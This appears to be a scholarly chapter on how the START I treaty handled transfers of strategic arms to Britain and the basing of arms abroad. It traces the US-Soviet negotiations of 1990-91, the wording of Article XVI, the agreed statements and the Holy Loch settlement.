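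The solution worked because both sides could apply it by checking whether a launch site was on American soil, without deciding what the cooperation was for. They had no similarly simple test for the wider question of which weapons the United States could transfer.

### The argument over an open-ended exception

According to Kanter, the two sides had agreed by September 1990 on the texts of the conflicting-obligations clause and the transfer ban, with its exception for existing patterns of cooperation. The ban covered ICBMs, SLBMs, heavy bombers and nuclear air-launched cruise missiles, but not the technical help that the Soviet drafts of 1975 would also have banned. The Soviet Union had declared that it had no programmes for transferring such arms to third States, so in practice the exception would benefit only the United States and Britain.

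The American unilateral statement on how to read the exception remained in dispute. It described cooperation with Britain as essentially open-ended, extending beyond Trident II and SLBMs.

The Soviet Union had a strong textual argument for narrowing the exception. All American missile sales to Britain since 1963 had been of SLBMs. An exception for "existing" cooperation would naturally cover further SLBM sales, perhaps including a successor to Trident. If it also covered bombers and cruise missiles, which were not part of the Polaris agreement or its Trident extension, the word "existing" would limit which country could benefit but not which weapons it could receive.

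There was also a military argument, because Moscow had already accepted the sale of an exceptionally capable missile, Trident II. At the Washington summit talks, Viktor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, argued that Trident II was very accurate and did not differ from the MX, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The MX was an American land-based missile that Soviet experts regarded as a first-strike weapon. Karpov was discussing the agenda for future negotiations, not Britain, but his comparison shows how capable a missile the Soviet side thought it was letting Britain buy.

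Moscow was also worried about air-launched cruise missiles. On 18 May Gorbachev complained to Baker that the United States was keeping the weapons it had concentrated on, including aircraft and cruise missiles, free of strict limits or inspections (Soviet minutes, *Record of conversation Between M S Gorbachev*, 1990, National Security Archive). He also estimated that the 60-bomber difference between the two sides' proposals meant a difference of 1,200 cruise missiles, or 20 per aircraft. At that rate, even a modest transfer of bombers to Britain would have added hundreds of uncounted weapons to the Western side.

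The treaty's rules on retired weapons widened the gap in the transfer ban. The United States refused to destroy the missiles it would withdraw under START because they were expensive and might be useful for other purposes, such as launching satellites. The Soviet delegation wanted them destroyed and raised this as a separate issue, but an open-ended exception would have let the United States give the retired missiles to Britain.

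Finally, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had to get the treaty through the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature. Soviet negotiators told the Americans that an open-ended provision for Britain would cause them a ratification problem. This was probably more than a bargaining line. In May, when discussing sea-launched cruise missiles, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze both told Baker that they would find it hard to defend the treaty before the Supreme Soviet.

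The United States and Britain began their reply by pointing out that Britain was not a party to the treaty and had not consented to any limit. Britain bought its long-range missiles only from the United States, so a rule on American sales would largely determine which ones it could own.

The Americans also argued, as they had at the Washington summit, that the British force would be too small to upset the balance. Kanter said in private that Britain would not modernise its strategic forces beyond Trident during the life of the treaty, so the dispute over principle was "likely to have no practical effect".

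Washington did not accept the limit on American sales, partly because of the assurances it had given since SALT II. Britain also had reason to worry that a limit in one treaty could become the starting point for a tighter one in the next, since Washington and Moscow were already discussing a further round of reductions. European allies had feared the same thing about SALT II's limits on cruise missiles.

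John Major, who succeeded Thatcher as prime minister in November 1990, explained the British position in a parliamentary answer on 27 June 1991 (Hansard, 1991). He said that British forces would not be part of the agreement because the talks were bilateral. Trident would provide the minimum needed for an effective deterrent, and the planned American and Soviet reductions did not change what Britain needed. If the two countries made substantial further cuts and missile defences did not improve significantly, Britain would consider how best to contribute to arms control. Britain therefore did not claim a permanent exemption, but it wanted to decide for itself when to join.

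The American reply addresses the Soviet military concern better than it addresses the wording of the exception. The exception did not require the British force to stay small, so the United States was asking Moscow to rely on British and American intentions. A ceiling on the number of weapons transferred would have met the Soviet concern more directly than a list of permitted types. But it would also have put a figure for British forces into a treaty Britain had not signed, which London would have liked even less than the list.

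### Burt's compromise

In August 1990 Burt proposed giving the Soviet Union most of what it wanted. He did so in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, document 152 in the State Department's published volume on START I. He wrote it for Reginald Bartholomew, the under secretary of state who was about to meet Karpov in Moscow, and faxed a copy to Kanter, asking him to keep it closely held. The memorandum covers all the unresolved START issues. Burt explained that it ignored negotiating tactics and concentrated on realistic bottom lines.

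Burt suggested defining the existing pattern of cooperation with Britain "a little more narrowly". Cooperation on SLBMs could continue indefinitely, so Britain could buy a successor to Trident, but the United States would rule out future transfers of ICBMs, heavy bombers and air-launched cruise missiles.

Burt was concerned about timing, though he did not think the Soviet Union had the better argument. Washington was "prepared to fall on its sword" over non-circumvention and expected Moscow to give way. If neither side gave way, the British exception could become the last issue keeping the two presidents from a treaty, leaving Thatcher in what Burt called a very difficult, exposed position. He wanted to consult the British fairly soon to avoid a last-minute row.

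This would have been a small concession in practice, because Britain was buying SLBMs, planned no other strategic weapons and could have replaced Trident with a similar missile. But it would have limited America's promise of unrestricted cooperation with Britain to one type of weapon.

Bartholomew and Karpov then met in Moscow, where the Soviet side proposed nearly the same terms that the chief American negotiator had privately recommended. It would accept future American cooperation with Britain if the treaty limited this to SLBMs. As the Americans understood the offer, it allowed a successor to Trident but prohibited transfers of other systems, such as nuclear air-launched cruise missiles. The offer went somewhat further than the Soviet position in May, when Shevardnadze had accepted Trident II and expressed doubts about everything else.

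Kanter advised against accepting them in a memorandum to Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser. The memorandum was for a meeting on 19 September 1990, a week before Shevardnadze was due in the United States. Kanter predicted that the British would surely reject a limit to SLBMs, and that even asking for their reaction would damage relations with them. He saw little alternative for the United States but to "hang tough".

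The attached paper gave Scowcroft four options. The United States could keep its position. It could drop its demand for further limits on the largest Soviet missiles in return for Soviet acceptance of its position on Britain. It could declare that it had no plans to transfer strategic arms beyond its existing SLBM obligations to Britain, perhaps alongside a similar British declaration. Or it could agree to a binding limit, which was essentially Burt's idea.

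Kanter preferred the first, possibly with a tacit concession elsewhere, and was willing to consider the declarations as a "fig-leaf" for the Soviet Union. Thatcher would dislike even those, but Kanter thought she would also not want to be the last obstacle to a treaty. The same difficulty had led Burt to suggest a compromise. He thought Washington should give some ground early, while Kanter expected that it could hold out and let Moscow move, a view that events soon supported.

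### From a binding limit to a warning

Within about two weeks of Kanter's memorandum, the Soviet delegation stopped insisting on a limit. Burt spent several hours with Nazarkin before Baker and Shevardnadze met on 3 October. In another *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, Burt told Baker that Shevardnadze wanted to close the issue. The Soviet side still preferred a statement from the United States, alone or with Britain, but it seemed willing to make its own statement instead. This would say that the Soviet Union would consider it grounds for withdrawing from START if the United States expanded its cooperation with Britain beyond SLBMs.

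| | Soviet position | A successor to Trident | Bombers or air-launched cruise missiles for Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1990 | Accepts Trident II but objects to the open-ended American statement | In doubt | Unacceptable |
| September 1990 | Treaty should limit cooperation to SLBMs | Permitted | Prohibited |
| October 1990 | Would declare that cooperation beyond SLBMs is grounds for withdrawal | Permitted | Permitted, but the Soviet Union might leave the treaty |

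The October offer kept the SLBM line but removed its legal effect. An American sale of cruise missiles to Britain would have violated the treaty under the September proposal but been legal under the October one. The Soviet Union could then have responded to the sale only by withdrawing from the treaty.

START's supreme interests clause would already allow either party to withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its most vital interests. The Soviet statement would therefore give notice of how Moscow might use this existing right. It still had some deterrent value, since a U.S. president considering a sale of the kind the statement described would know in advance that Moscow might withdraw in response.

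The issue then seems to have become less pressing. On 19 December, after ministerial meetings in Washington and Houston, the State Department sent its delegation detailed instructions. The *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990) covers missile test data, the B-1 bomber, the lifting power of Soviet missiles and even satellite telephones for inspectors, but it does not mention Britain. The omission is consistent with the October talks having reduced the dispute to wording, but does not prove it.

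Linton Brooks replaced Burt as head of the American delegation in early 1991. At the final session on 29 July, the two sides exchanged statements. The Soviet Union said it would have the right to withdraw if the British arrangement changed in a way that circumvented the treaty and altered the strategic balance. The statement did not mention a limit to SLBMs, so even the Soviet warning no longer included Burt's distinction between submarine missiles and everything else.

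### Why Moscow settled

The American documents show Soviet motives mostly through what Soviet diplomats chose to tell Americans. They make three things about the settlement fairly clear. Shevardnadze wanted to finish the treaty and said so through Nazarkin in April and October. Moscow did not object to the only sale Britain had arranged. The United States had refused at every meeting, including the summit, to accept a limit.

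The rest is inference, and the best-supported part concerns ratification. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze needed something to show the Supreme Soviet, and a warning about Britain could serve that purpose even if it changed little. Gorbachev had reasoned this way about sea-launched cruise missiles in May. The Americans would not allow inspections of their ships, so he asked them to reaffirm that both sides would keep looking for a means of verification. Soviet leaders could then at least tell the legislature that they had not abandoned the issue.

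Nazarkin's part in the talks also helps to explain the form of the settlement. The Soviet Union had already settled for a unilateral statement instead of a binding commitment on missile defence, which mattered far more to Moscow, as Nazarkin had suggested in 1986. Once it had accepted this for the ABM Treaty, it could hardly insist on more for weapons that Britain had no plans to buy. Burt had called the planned ABM statement "basically harmless" in the August memorandum, so the Soviet side was offering a solution that the Americans had already come to accept.

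A trade is possible but harder to support. Kanter had suggested giving way on another issue, such as throw-weight, the load a missile can carry towards its target. The United States had wanted the Soviet Union to cut the total throw-weight of its missiles by 50 per cent, and by December it was offering to accept 46 per cent, but as part of a package on throw-weight and the counting of warheads. Nazarkin likewise linked flight tests of the largest Soviet missiles to limits on the Backfire bomber, not to Britain. Burt did connect the British question to other issues in October, but he reported that settling it first would make it easier for Moscow to settle the basing of American weapons abroad and the treatment of some non-nuclear cruise missiles.

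Soviet weakness probably mattered too. Kanter had already described the Soviet Union as weakened in September 1990. The State Department's *Preface* to the START I volume describes a steep decline of the Soviet economy around the time of the Gulf War in January 1991, after which President Bush told his advisers to sprint for an agreement. The 1991 crisis came too late to explain why the Soviets stopped demanding a binding limit, since Nazarkin had already offered to settle for a statement, but it might explain why the reference to SLBMs later disappeared.

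Moscow gave up little of practical value. The limit it wanted would have banned sales that neither London nor Washington was planning, and Moscow kept the right to leave the treaty if that changed. It is unclear how readily it would have left. The earlier Soviet statement had named US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as a reason to abandon START, but when the United States withdrew in 2002, Russia stayed in START, as Nazarkin notes.

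## 1991: what the START I clauses say

START I deals with arms transfers to other countries in two short passages, Article XVI and the First Agreed Statement. Both contain an exception for cooperation that already existed, and neither mentions Britain, Trident or submarines. Readers have to infer from a few general phrases what the United States could sell and to whom. On 29 July 1991 the two delegations exchanged statements on how they understood those phrases, and they described the British arrangement differently.

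### Where the ban is

Article XVI, in the State Department's *START Treaty*, has three sentences. The first is the conflicting-obligations clause. The second requires the parties to consult about any ambiguity through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which they created to discuss compliance. The third exempts patterns of cooperation that a party already had with a third State when the treaty was signed.

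The transfer ban is in an annex, in the first sentence of the First Agreed Statement. The next sentence exempts existing patterns of cooperation from both the ban and Article XVI. This is their only exemption from the ban, but Article XVI also contains its own exemption for them.

The American commentary, published by the Federation of American Scientists, treats the first two sentences of Article XVI as redundant. Customary international law already forbids a state to make promises that conflict with a treaty it has joined, and Article XV already lets either party call a meeting of the commission. On this reading, the article matters only for its exception.

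The exception to this rule was useful even though the rule was redundant. If the exception had covered only the transfer ban, the Soviet Union could have argued that a new missile contract with Britain conflicted with the treaty's limits and so broke Article XVI.

The two versions of the exception differ slightly. Article XVI exempts existing patterns of cooperation from "this provision", while the agreed statement exempts them from "the provisions of Article XVI", which include the duty to consult. The difference has little practical effect, because the Soviet Union could still have raised a British sale as a compliance question in the commission set up by Article XV. However, the commission consisted of the parties and had no independent judge to decide whether a sale fell within the exception.

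The exception lifted only those two rules. In its dealings with Britain, the United States still had to obey the rest of the treaty, including the limits on re-entry vehicles for any missile it launched from American soil.

### What the ban covers

START I does not define "strategic offensive arms". According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the negotiators could not agree on a definition, so they listed and defined the types of weapon they were limiting. The scope of the transfer ban therefore depends on the words "subject to the limitations of the Treaty". A party may not transfer an ICBM, an SLBM or a heavy bomber, but it may transfer weapons the treaty does not limit.

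START I leaves out some important weapons. The United States refused to include its aircraft in Europe and on carriers. It also kept out nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, while the Soviet Union kept out its Backfire bomber. *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, another part of the American commentary, explains that the two governments covered the cruise missiles and the Backfire with political declarations instead. Each side would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union would have no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy. The declarations do not mention transfers. The United States could have sold Britain sea-launched cruise missiles without their warheads, and the Soviet Union could have sold Backfires to an ally, without breaking START I's ban on transfers.

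The transfer ban covers ballistic missiles without warheads, because START I treats a missile as an ICBM or SLBM whatever it carries. Britain was buying its missiles without warheads, so the sale needed the exception for allies.

The transfer ban also covers retired missiles. Article VII of *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) keeps SLBMs and silo-based ICBMs subject to the treaty's limitations until their owner has made them inoperable. A party therefore cannot retire a missile and give it to a new ally as surplus. It also cannot easily argue that it may transfer spare SLBMs because the treaty sets no overall ceiling on them.

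START I's coverage of future weapons is less certain. Both governments accepted that the treaty would cover new kinds of nuclear arms comparable to those on its list, but they disagreed about new non-nuclear ones. Under the Second Agreed Statement, either side could take such a dispute to the commission. The other side did not have to delay deployment during the talks, and the statement would not clearly have stopped it from supplying the weapon to an ally.

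The phrase "third States" became important within months of the signing, when the Soviet Union broke up and left strategic arms in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. If Russia alone had taken the Soviet Union's place in START I, the other three would have been third States with strategic missiles on their territory and no limits under the treaty. Instead, all four joined under the Lisbon protocol, so they could move missiles among themselves without making a transfer to a third State. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) dates the protocol to 23 May 1992.

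### What the exception covers

The exception applies to "any patterns of cooperation, including obligations, in the area of strategic offensive arms". The treaty does not define "patterns of cooperation" either. The phrase must cover more than contracts, since obligations are only one of the things it includes. It could extend to habits that no agreement requires, such as regular consultation between engineers or an expectation that the United States will offer Britain its next missile.

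The Federation of American Scientists commentary goes further and calls the phrase broader than any specific sales or cooperation agreement then in force. That reading is fair, but it does not establish how much broader the phrase is. A pattern with no defined limit would let the United States make the exception as broad as it wanted.

The phrase "existing at the time of signature" sets the cut-off at 31 July 1991. The treaty did not enter into force until 5 December 1994, according to the State Department. If the negotiators had used the later date, either government could have started arms cooperation with new countries in the three years between and claimed the exception for it.

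The July 1991 date determines which patterns of cooperation qualify, but it is less clear whether it also limits them to what they included at the time. On a narrow reading, the United States could only finish the deliveries it had promised by then. On a wide reading, its cooperation with Britain qualified and could continue to develop as it had before.

Article XVI gives some support to the wide reading. It forbids a party to "assume" conflicting obligations, which refers to future ones. The United States had already assumed its obligations under the Polaris agreement and the Trident extension, so these needed no exception. The article's exception therefore has an effect only if it also covers new agreements that continue an old pattern.

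The same argument does not work for the transfer ban, because without an exception the ban would have stopped future deliveries under old contracts. Britain had not yet sent its Trident II missiles to sea in 1991, so even a narrow exception would have been useful.

The other exceptions in the same annex, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, are better evidence for the wide reading. The negotiators exempted three Soviet Bison aircraft that carried oversized cargo and 37 naval Bear D aircraft from the rules on former heavy bombers. They also let two Soviet missile depots, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, stay closer to deployment areas than the rules normally allowed. A training site at Plesetsk received a similar exemption, but could hold no more than 12 non-deployed mobile launchers. If the Soviet Union eliminated the depots or the training site, it could not re-establish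 them.

So the negotiators knew how to limit an exception to a named thing, cap the numbers and end the exception when that thing no longer existed. They did none of this for cooperation with third States. Trident II would have been easy to name, even if a political relationship is harder to itemise than a depot, and the Soviet Union had tried to confine the exception to that missile.

### "Includes" and "consists of"

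*Joint Statements* (1991) contains the statements of 29 July. In the American statement, the United States declares that it has no existing patterns of cooperation "involving the transfer" of arms limited by START I, except with Britain. It defines that pattern as the help it has given for many years in maintaining and modernising the British deterrent. The pattern "currently includes" an agreement to sell Britain the Trident II weapons system.

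The Soviet Union replies that it takes note of this, but describes the American position differently. In the Soviet version, the pattern "currently consists of" the supply of Trident II missiles to Britain, with no mention of help with maintaining and modernising the deterrent.

| | American statement | Soviet statement |
|---|---|---|
| What the pattern is | Long-standing help to maintain and modernise the British deterrent | Supply of Trident II missiles |
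| Place of Trident II in it | One part of the current pattern | The whole of the current pattern |
| What happens if the pattern changes | Not mentioned | Possible withdrawal, if the change circumvents the treaty and alters the strategic balance |

The difference is unlikely to be a translation error, because the two delegations had negotiated the texts. It let each government describe the exception in a way it could defend. An American official could tell London that Trident was only the present example of a broader commitment, while a Soviet official could tell the Supreme Soviet that the exception covered one missile.

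The American commentary nevertheless emphasises that the Soviet Union also used "currently", and concludes that both parties understood the pattern as maintaining an independent deterrent, not as any specific weapon or category of weapons. This conclusion goes too far. By using "currently", the Soviet Union conceded that the pattern might change, but it did not accept that every kind of change was allowed. Taking note of a statement does not mean agreeing with it, and the Soviet Union did not repeat the part on which the American conclusion depends.

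Both statements quote the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, as saying that Britain's strategic force would remain "a minimum one in no way comparable to" those of the two larger powers. The United States endorses this, and the Soviet Union takes the endorsement into account. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, the Americans included it in deference to Soviet worries about unrestricted support for British modernisation.

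The quotation gave the Soviet Union some assurance about size after it had failed to get a limit on type. But it contains no number, and the British government did not base its minimum on the size of other arsenals. In a written answer dated 4 July, less than four weeks before the statements, the defence minister Archie Hamilton said that the overriding consideration was whether the force would remain effective against improving Soviet defences (Hansard, 1991). If the Soviet Union had built more missile defences, Britain could have enlarged its force and still called it a minimum one.

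"In no way comparable" is a firmer standard because it sets Britain's force against those of the United States and the Soviet Union. The 64 launchers on four British submarines would equal 4 per cent of the 1,600 missiles and bombers that START I allowed each side. Britain could have bought several times as many before anyone would have called the forces comparable. The United States endorsed a British intention but did not promise to refuse a larger order.

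### The threat to withdraw

In the last paragraph of its statement, the Soviet Union warns about withdrawal if a change in the cooperation with Britain circumvents the treaty's "terms and purposes" and alters the strategic balance.

Both conditions have to be met, since an "and" joins them. A new type of weapon in small numbers might fit the Soviet idea of circumvention without changing the balance between forces of 6,000 warheads each. The version that Burt reported in October 1990 would have made any expansion of the cooperation beyond SLBMs grounds for withdrawal. That would have been easier to apply, because an observer could have identified such an expansion from a contract, but can't tell from one whether a sale alters the strategic balance.

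Like the October 1990 version, the warning gave the Soviet Union no new right. Under Article XVII, the supreme interests clause, the withdrawing party alone judges whether its reasons are good enough, although the events it cites must relate to the treaty's subject matter. It must give six months' notice and include a statement of those events.

Even so, the United States answered the warning about Britain differently from the similar Soviet warning of 13 June 1991 about the ABM Treaty. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, the United States responded to the earlier warning by saying that such statements had no legal or military foundation. It did not say this in its statement on Britain.

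The wording of Article XVII may help to explain the milder reply. In the American commentary, the treaty's subject matter is strategic offensive arms. The Americans could argue that missile defences were a separate subject, but they could hardly say that about the sale of long-range missiles. The Soviet Union therefore had a stronger case for treating a missile sale to Britain as grounds for withdrawal than it had for missile defence, even though it cared much more about missile defence. The milder reply may also have been a courtesy, since the statements on Britain, unlike those on missile defence, were the product of a bargain.

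### An exception with one beneficiary

The exception, as worded, applies to both parties. It covers "any patterns" between "a Party" and "a third State", so the Soviet Union could also have used it if it had been supplying strategic arms to an ally. It had not been doing so, and it confirmed this in a separate statement dated 31 July. The delegations accidentally left that statement out of the final session, and the Soviet foreign ministry handed it over only in September.

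The American commentary concludes that Article XVI therefore prohibited the Soviet Union from starting any such pattern. But the prohibition on transfers comes from the First Agreed Statement, and it would have applied to new patterns without the Soviet declaration, because the exception covered only those that existed at signature in July 1991. The declaration also stopped Moscow from later claiming that an older arrangement qualified for the exception. The American statement did the same to Washington for arrangements with any country except Britain.

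The result was unequal because the United States could keep arming Britain, perhaps with better weapons each decade, while the Soviet Union could not start arming any ally. A state that gained a close ally in 1995 could not arm it as the United States had armed Britain.

The case for accepting the exception is that both governments gave up the freedom to supply strategic arms to new countries, and the United States had many more rich allies that might have wanted them. The ban ended no existing Soviet sales. Without the exception, only the United States would have had to break a contract, although the ban would have looked more equal.

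That argument is persuasive for Trident II, which the United States had agreed to sell before the START talks began, but it weakens as the exception widens. If the United States could sell Britain any strategic weapon, it would be keeping a general freedom that the Soviet Union had given up, and the existing contract would no longer justify the difference. The general wording of the exception partly hid this inequality. At the final session, Nazarkin said the treaty served both sides equally. The American delegation reported to the State Department that he seemed to have Soviet critics in mind.

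### How much weight each document has

The American commentary separates documents that are part of the treaty from those that help to interpret it.

| Document | Weight according to the American commentary |
|---|---|
| Articles XVI and XVII | Legally binding |
| First Agreed Statement, with the ban and its exception | Legally binding, with the same standing as an article |
| Joint statements of 29 July, on other subjects | Authoritative interpretations, but not part of the treaty |
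| American and Soviet statements on non-circumvention | Equivalent to a joint statement, as a record of mutual intent |
| American statement on the B-2 bomber | Politically binding |

Placing the transfer ban in an annex does not weaken it. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the negotiators put some provisions they settled late into agreed statements, and the order of those statements has no significance. The parties would have had to amend the treaty to narrow or remove the British exception.

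International law does not govern a politically binding promise. A government can abandon one without legal penalty, though the other side may respond politically. The American statement on the B-2 bomber includes a sentence declaring it politically binding for the life of the treaty. The statement on Britain has no such sentence, so by comparison it looks like a description of policy rather than a promise to keep the policy unchanged.

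The commentary's classification of the two non-circumvention statements is harder to accept. It groups them with statements that record agreed understandings, rather than with those that set out each side's position on a possible future dispute. But the most important sentences in the two texts do not match, and one text contains a threat to leave the treaty if a future dispute went badly, which is a position on such a dispute.

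The record of the final session supports this objection. The delegations listed the texts as "reciprocal" statements, separately from the joint ones. According to the telegram to the State Department, the two ambassadors agreed that all the statements would go into the negotiating record as reflecting "the positions of the sides". The commentary is also an American document, which the administration prepared to explain the treaty to the Senate, so it is good evidence of what the United States thought it had agreed to but weaker evidence of the Soviet view.

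In their statements, both governments accepted that Britain was the only country with an existing pattern of transfers, that Trident II was part of it, and that the pattern might change. Otherwise, each statement gives its own government's interpretation of a binding exception.

### Four hypothetical deals

Suppose first that the United States had sold Britain a successor to Trident II. SLBMs are subject to the treaty's limitations and Britain is a third State, so the sale would have needed the exception. Before 1991, the cooperation had moved from Polaris to Trident I, then to Trident II. The British government's 1980 paper on replacing Polaris, *The United Kingdom Strategic Nuclear Deterrent Force*, described the Trident arrangement as broadly similar to the Nassau agreement of 1962. Replacing one American SLBM with the next was therefore part of the pattern that existed at signature.

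The text comes close to establishing that Britain could buy a successor to Trident II, although a Soviet lawyer could argue that "currently consists of" limits the exception to Trident II itself. The Soviet Union's own proposal of September 1990 would have allowed a successor, and Article V of START I lets the parties modernise and replace their arms except where the treaty prohibits it. It would also be strange to let the United States replace Trident II in its own submarines while requiring Britain to keep a missile that its supplier no longer used. How many successors Britain could buy remains unclear because the exception gives no number.

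A sale of heavy bombers to Britain is much more doubtful. Bombers fall within the ban, and the United States had sold Britain only SLBMs under the Polaris agreement and its extension. On the ordinary meaning of "existing", a bomber sale looks like a new pattern, even though Britain was already a customer. A Soviet lawyer could also cite Baker's assurance to Shevardnadze in May 1990 that the patterns would not be transformed, although the American statement of July 1991 contains no such assurance.

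The United States would answer that the exception covers cooperation "in the area of strategic offensive arms", which includes bombers as well as submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). It could add that the Soviet Union had asked to limit the exception to SLBMs, failed and signed anyway. The American reading is probably the stronger one in law, though mainly because of this negotiating history, which matters a good deal when wording is unclear, and less because of the words themselves.

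The size of the sale would have mattered more to Moscow than the treaty's wording. Article V allows up to 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles on an American heavy bomber. Thirty aircraft with that load would carry 600 missiles, none of which would count towards the American total. The Soviet Union could plausibly have called that a change in the strategic balance and given notice of withdrawal. With five aircraft, it would have struggled to meet its own second condition. Either way, the commission could have discussed the sale but not ruled on it.

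A US sale of ICBMs or SLBMs to France would have been the clearest breach of the First Agreed Statement. France was a third State, the ban covered both types of missile, and the United States had declared that it had no existing pattern of transfers except with Britain.

Even if American engineers had been advising French missile designers before 1991, that would have been a poor argument for allowing the missile sale under the exception. The exception requires existing cooperation in the area of strategic offensive arms but does not require that the cooperation involve transfers, and the American statement denies only patterns that do. Washington might therefore have called the advice an existing pattern and the sale its next stage. But the sale would have turned the advice into cooperation involving transfers, which the United States had said it did not have with France. The Federation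 of American Scientists commentary also names the cooperation with Britain as the only existing pattern of either party.

START I did not bind Britain, so Britain could not have broken it by passing an American missile to France. SALT II's promise not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states" would have addressed such a scheme directly, but neither Article XVI of START I nor its First Agreed Statement contains those words. The ban would not have applied if Britain had acted alone. If Washington had arranged the resale in advance, however, the Soviet Union could still have argued, rightly in substance, that this was an American transfer to France in two steps.

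If the United States had given an ally missile designs and engineering advice but no hardware, the transfer would have been legal, because the ban covers only hardware and Article XVI forbids only what another provision already rules out. For Britain, the exception would have protected the transfer even if the ban had covered it. The Soviet Union was equally free to give its own allies this kind of help.

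The omission is unlikely to have been an oversight. The ABM Treaty's agreed statement had covered technical descriptions and blueprints, and the Soviet drafts of 1975 had also covered components. The START I negotiators had both texts as precedents but banned only the transfer of arms. The remaining dispute would be about when parts count as a missile. Even where START I treats a first stage as the whole missile, an ally with the necessary factories could build that stage from American drawings without the United States transferring anything the treaty limited.

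## 1991: the ban on basing strategic arms abroad

Stationing a weapon in another country does not transfer it, so START I's transfer ban did not stop the United States from keeping its own missiles in Scotland. Paragraph 28 of Article V covers stationing. In the text published by the State Department, each party undertakes not to base arms limited by the treaty outside "its national territory". The Soviet Union had proposed this ban, as Secretary of State Baker acknowledged in a letter on the day of signing. Unlike the transfer ban, which exempted existing patterns of cooperation, paragraph 28 has no exception for allies.

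### Home bases and visits

Submarines and bombers spend much of their time away from their home bases, so the two sides had to agree on what "base" meant. In the Eighth Agreed Statement, published by the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed to base their strategic arms only at permanent bases on their own territory. These bases had to be listed in the treaty and equipped for the "long-term operation" of the arms.

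The same statement preserves each party's rights under international law of passage for its submarines and aircraft, and of visits by its submarines to foreign ports. The American commentary, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, specifies that this includes ballistic missile submarines. An American submarine carrying Trident missiles could therefore call at a British port. The statement does not limit how long or how often submarines may visit, or require notice of the visits. It contains no similar permission for land-based missiles, so the United States could not have stationed an ICBM in an allied country even briefly without risking an accusation that it had violated the treaty.

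The American commentary counts island territories such as Guam and Puerto Rico as national territory. The ban depended on who owned the territory rather than how close it was to the other side, so the United States could open a permanent bomber base on Guam, in the western Pacific, but not in Britain. In the Eighteenth Agreed Statement, the parties recorded that no heavy bombers were permanently based on Guam when they signed, and that the treaty's listing and inspection rules would apply if the United States based any there later.

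The ban also helped with verification. According to the American commentary on the treaty's articles, from the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators restricted where arms could be to make the treaty easier to verify. Inspectors could visit listed bases, so the negotiators tried to prevent either side from keeping weapons elsewhere. They banned underground shelters that missile submarines could enter, because a submarine in a tunnel could escape inspections of its re-entry vehicles. They also limited each side to two missile submarines in dry dock near each base, since inspectors could not check submarines there. A permanent base in an allied country would have created the same inspection problem on a larger scale.

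Like the transfer ban, paragraph 28 covers only arms that the treaty limits, so the United States could keep shorter-range nuclear aircraft and their bombs in Europe. In November 2007 the chief of the Russian General Staff wanted any new agreement to go further and rule out stationing nuclear weapons outside national borders, according to DefenceTalk's *Nukes Must Stay Within National Borders Says Russian Army Chief* (2007).

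### Bombers on temporary duty

The Eighth Agreed Statement also lets a party station heavy bombers abroad temporarily, for purposes "not inconsistent with the Treaty". The American commentary says these purposes could include conventional military operations against a third State. Baker had already told Shevardnadze, in a December 1990 letter about cruise missiles, that the United States could not let START limit its conventional capabilities. He cited recent events in the Gulf, where Iraq had invaded Kuwait four months earlier. The letter is reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991).

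A party had to notify the other through diplomatic channels if its bombers stayed abroad for more than 30 days, or if it had more than 30 of them abroad at once.

| Heavy bombers abroad at once | Length of stay | Notice to the other party |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Three weeks | None |
| 20 | Six weeks | Before the end of the 30th day |
| 40 | Three weeks | Within 48 hours |

These thresholds trigger a notice requirement but do not cap the number of bombers or the length of their stay. The 48 hours start once the bombers are already abroad, so the notice would be of little use as a warning of attack, but it would help the other side account for bombers missing from their home bases. The bombers still counted towards the 1,600 limit wherever they were, but inspectors could not follow them.

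The agreed statement does not define "temporary". If the United States had kept 25 bombers at a British airfield for two years, replacing each aircraft every three weeks, it might have argued that no bomber had stayed long enough to require notice. The wording favours the Soviet Union on this point, because the rule refers to stationing "heavy bombers" abroad, not to the time any one aircraft spends there. The Soviet Union could also have argued that an airfield supporting bombers for two years had become a base. If the United States had given notice on time, the Soviet Union would have had only this second argument, and the statement gives no number of days after which a temporary stay becomes basing.

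### Holy Loch

The Soviet Union regarded American missile submarine operations at Holy Loch, a Scottish inlet the submarines had used for almost thirty years, as basing. The United States disagreed, saying that the submarines used Holy Loch for long periods but had their permanent bases at home.

Each side could find support in the treaty's wording. The Americans could point out that the ban applied to where a submarine was based, and that each of theirs had a home base in the United States. The Soviet Union could answer that a tender, a ship that supplies and services submarines, let the U.S. Navy keep operating them from Scotland year after year. Another rule helped the Americans by treating spare SLBMs aboard a missile tender as located at the tender's home base, wherever the ship was. The commentary calls this a bookkeeping convenience, but applied literally, the rule would have counted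 spare missiles in a Scottish loch as being at a base in the United States.

The Soviet view fits the purpose of the ban better. The arrangement was permanent even though individual submarines came and went, and it kept American missiles operating from a place that Soviet inspectors could not visit.

The dispute ended because the United States decided to leave, for "programmatic, not arms control reasons", according to the American commentary on the ministers' letters, from the Federation of American Scientists. The Navy was moving to Ohio-class submarines, which operated from permanent bases and did not rely on tenders stationed abroad. The administration had reason to play down any concession, but the change of submarine makes its explanation plausible.

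Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, recorded the settlement in letters dated 31 July 1991, though the two sides had negotiated the contents in late 1990. Baker repeated that the United States did not regard Holy Loch as basing, but he promised to withdraw US ballistic missile submarines from there within five months of the treaty's entry into force and not to set up a similar arrangement for such submarines. Bessmertnykh accepted and stated that the Soviet Union had no strategic arms based abroad and no arrangement like Holy Loch, and promised not to create one.

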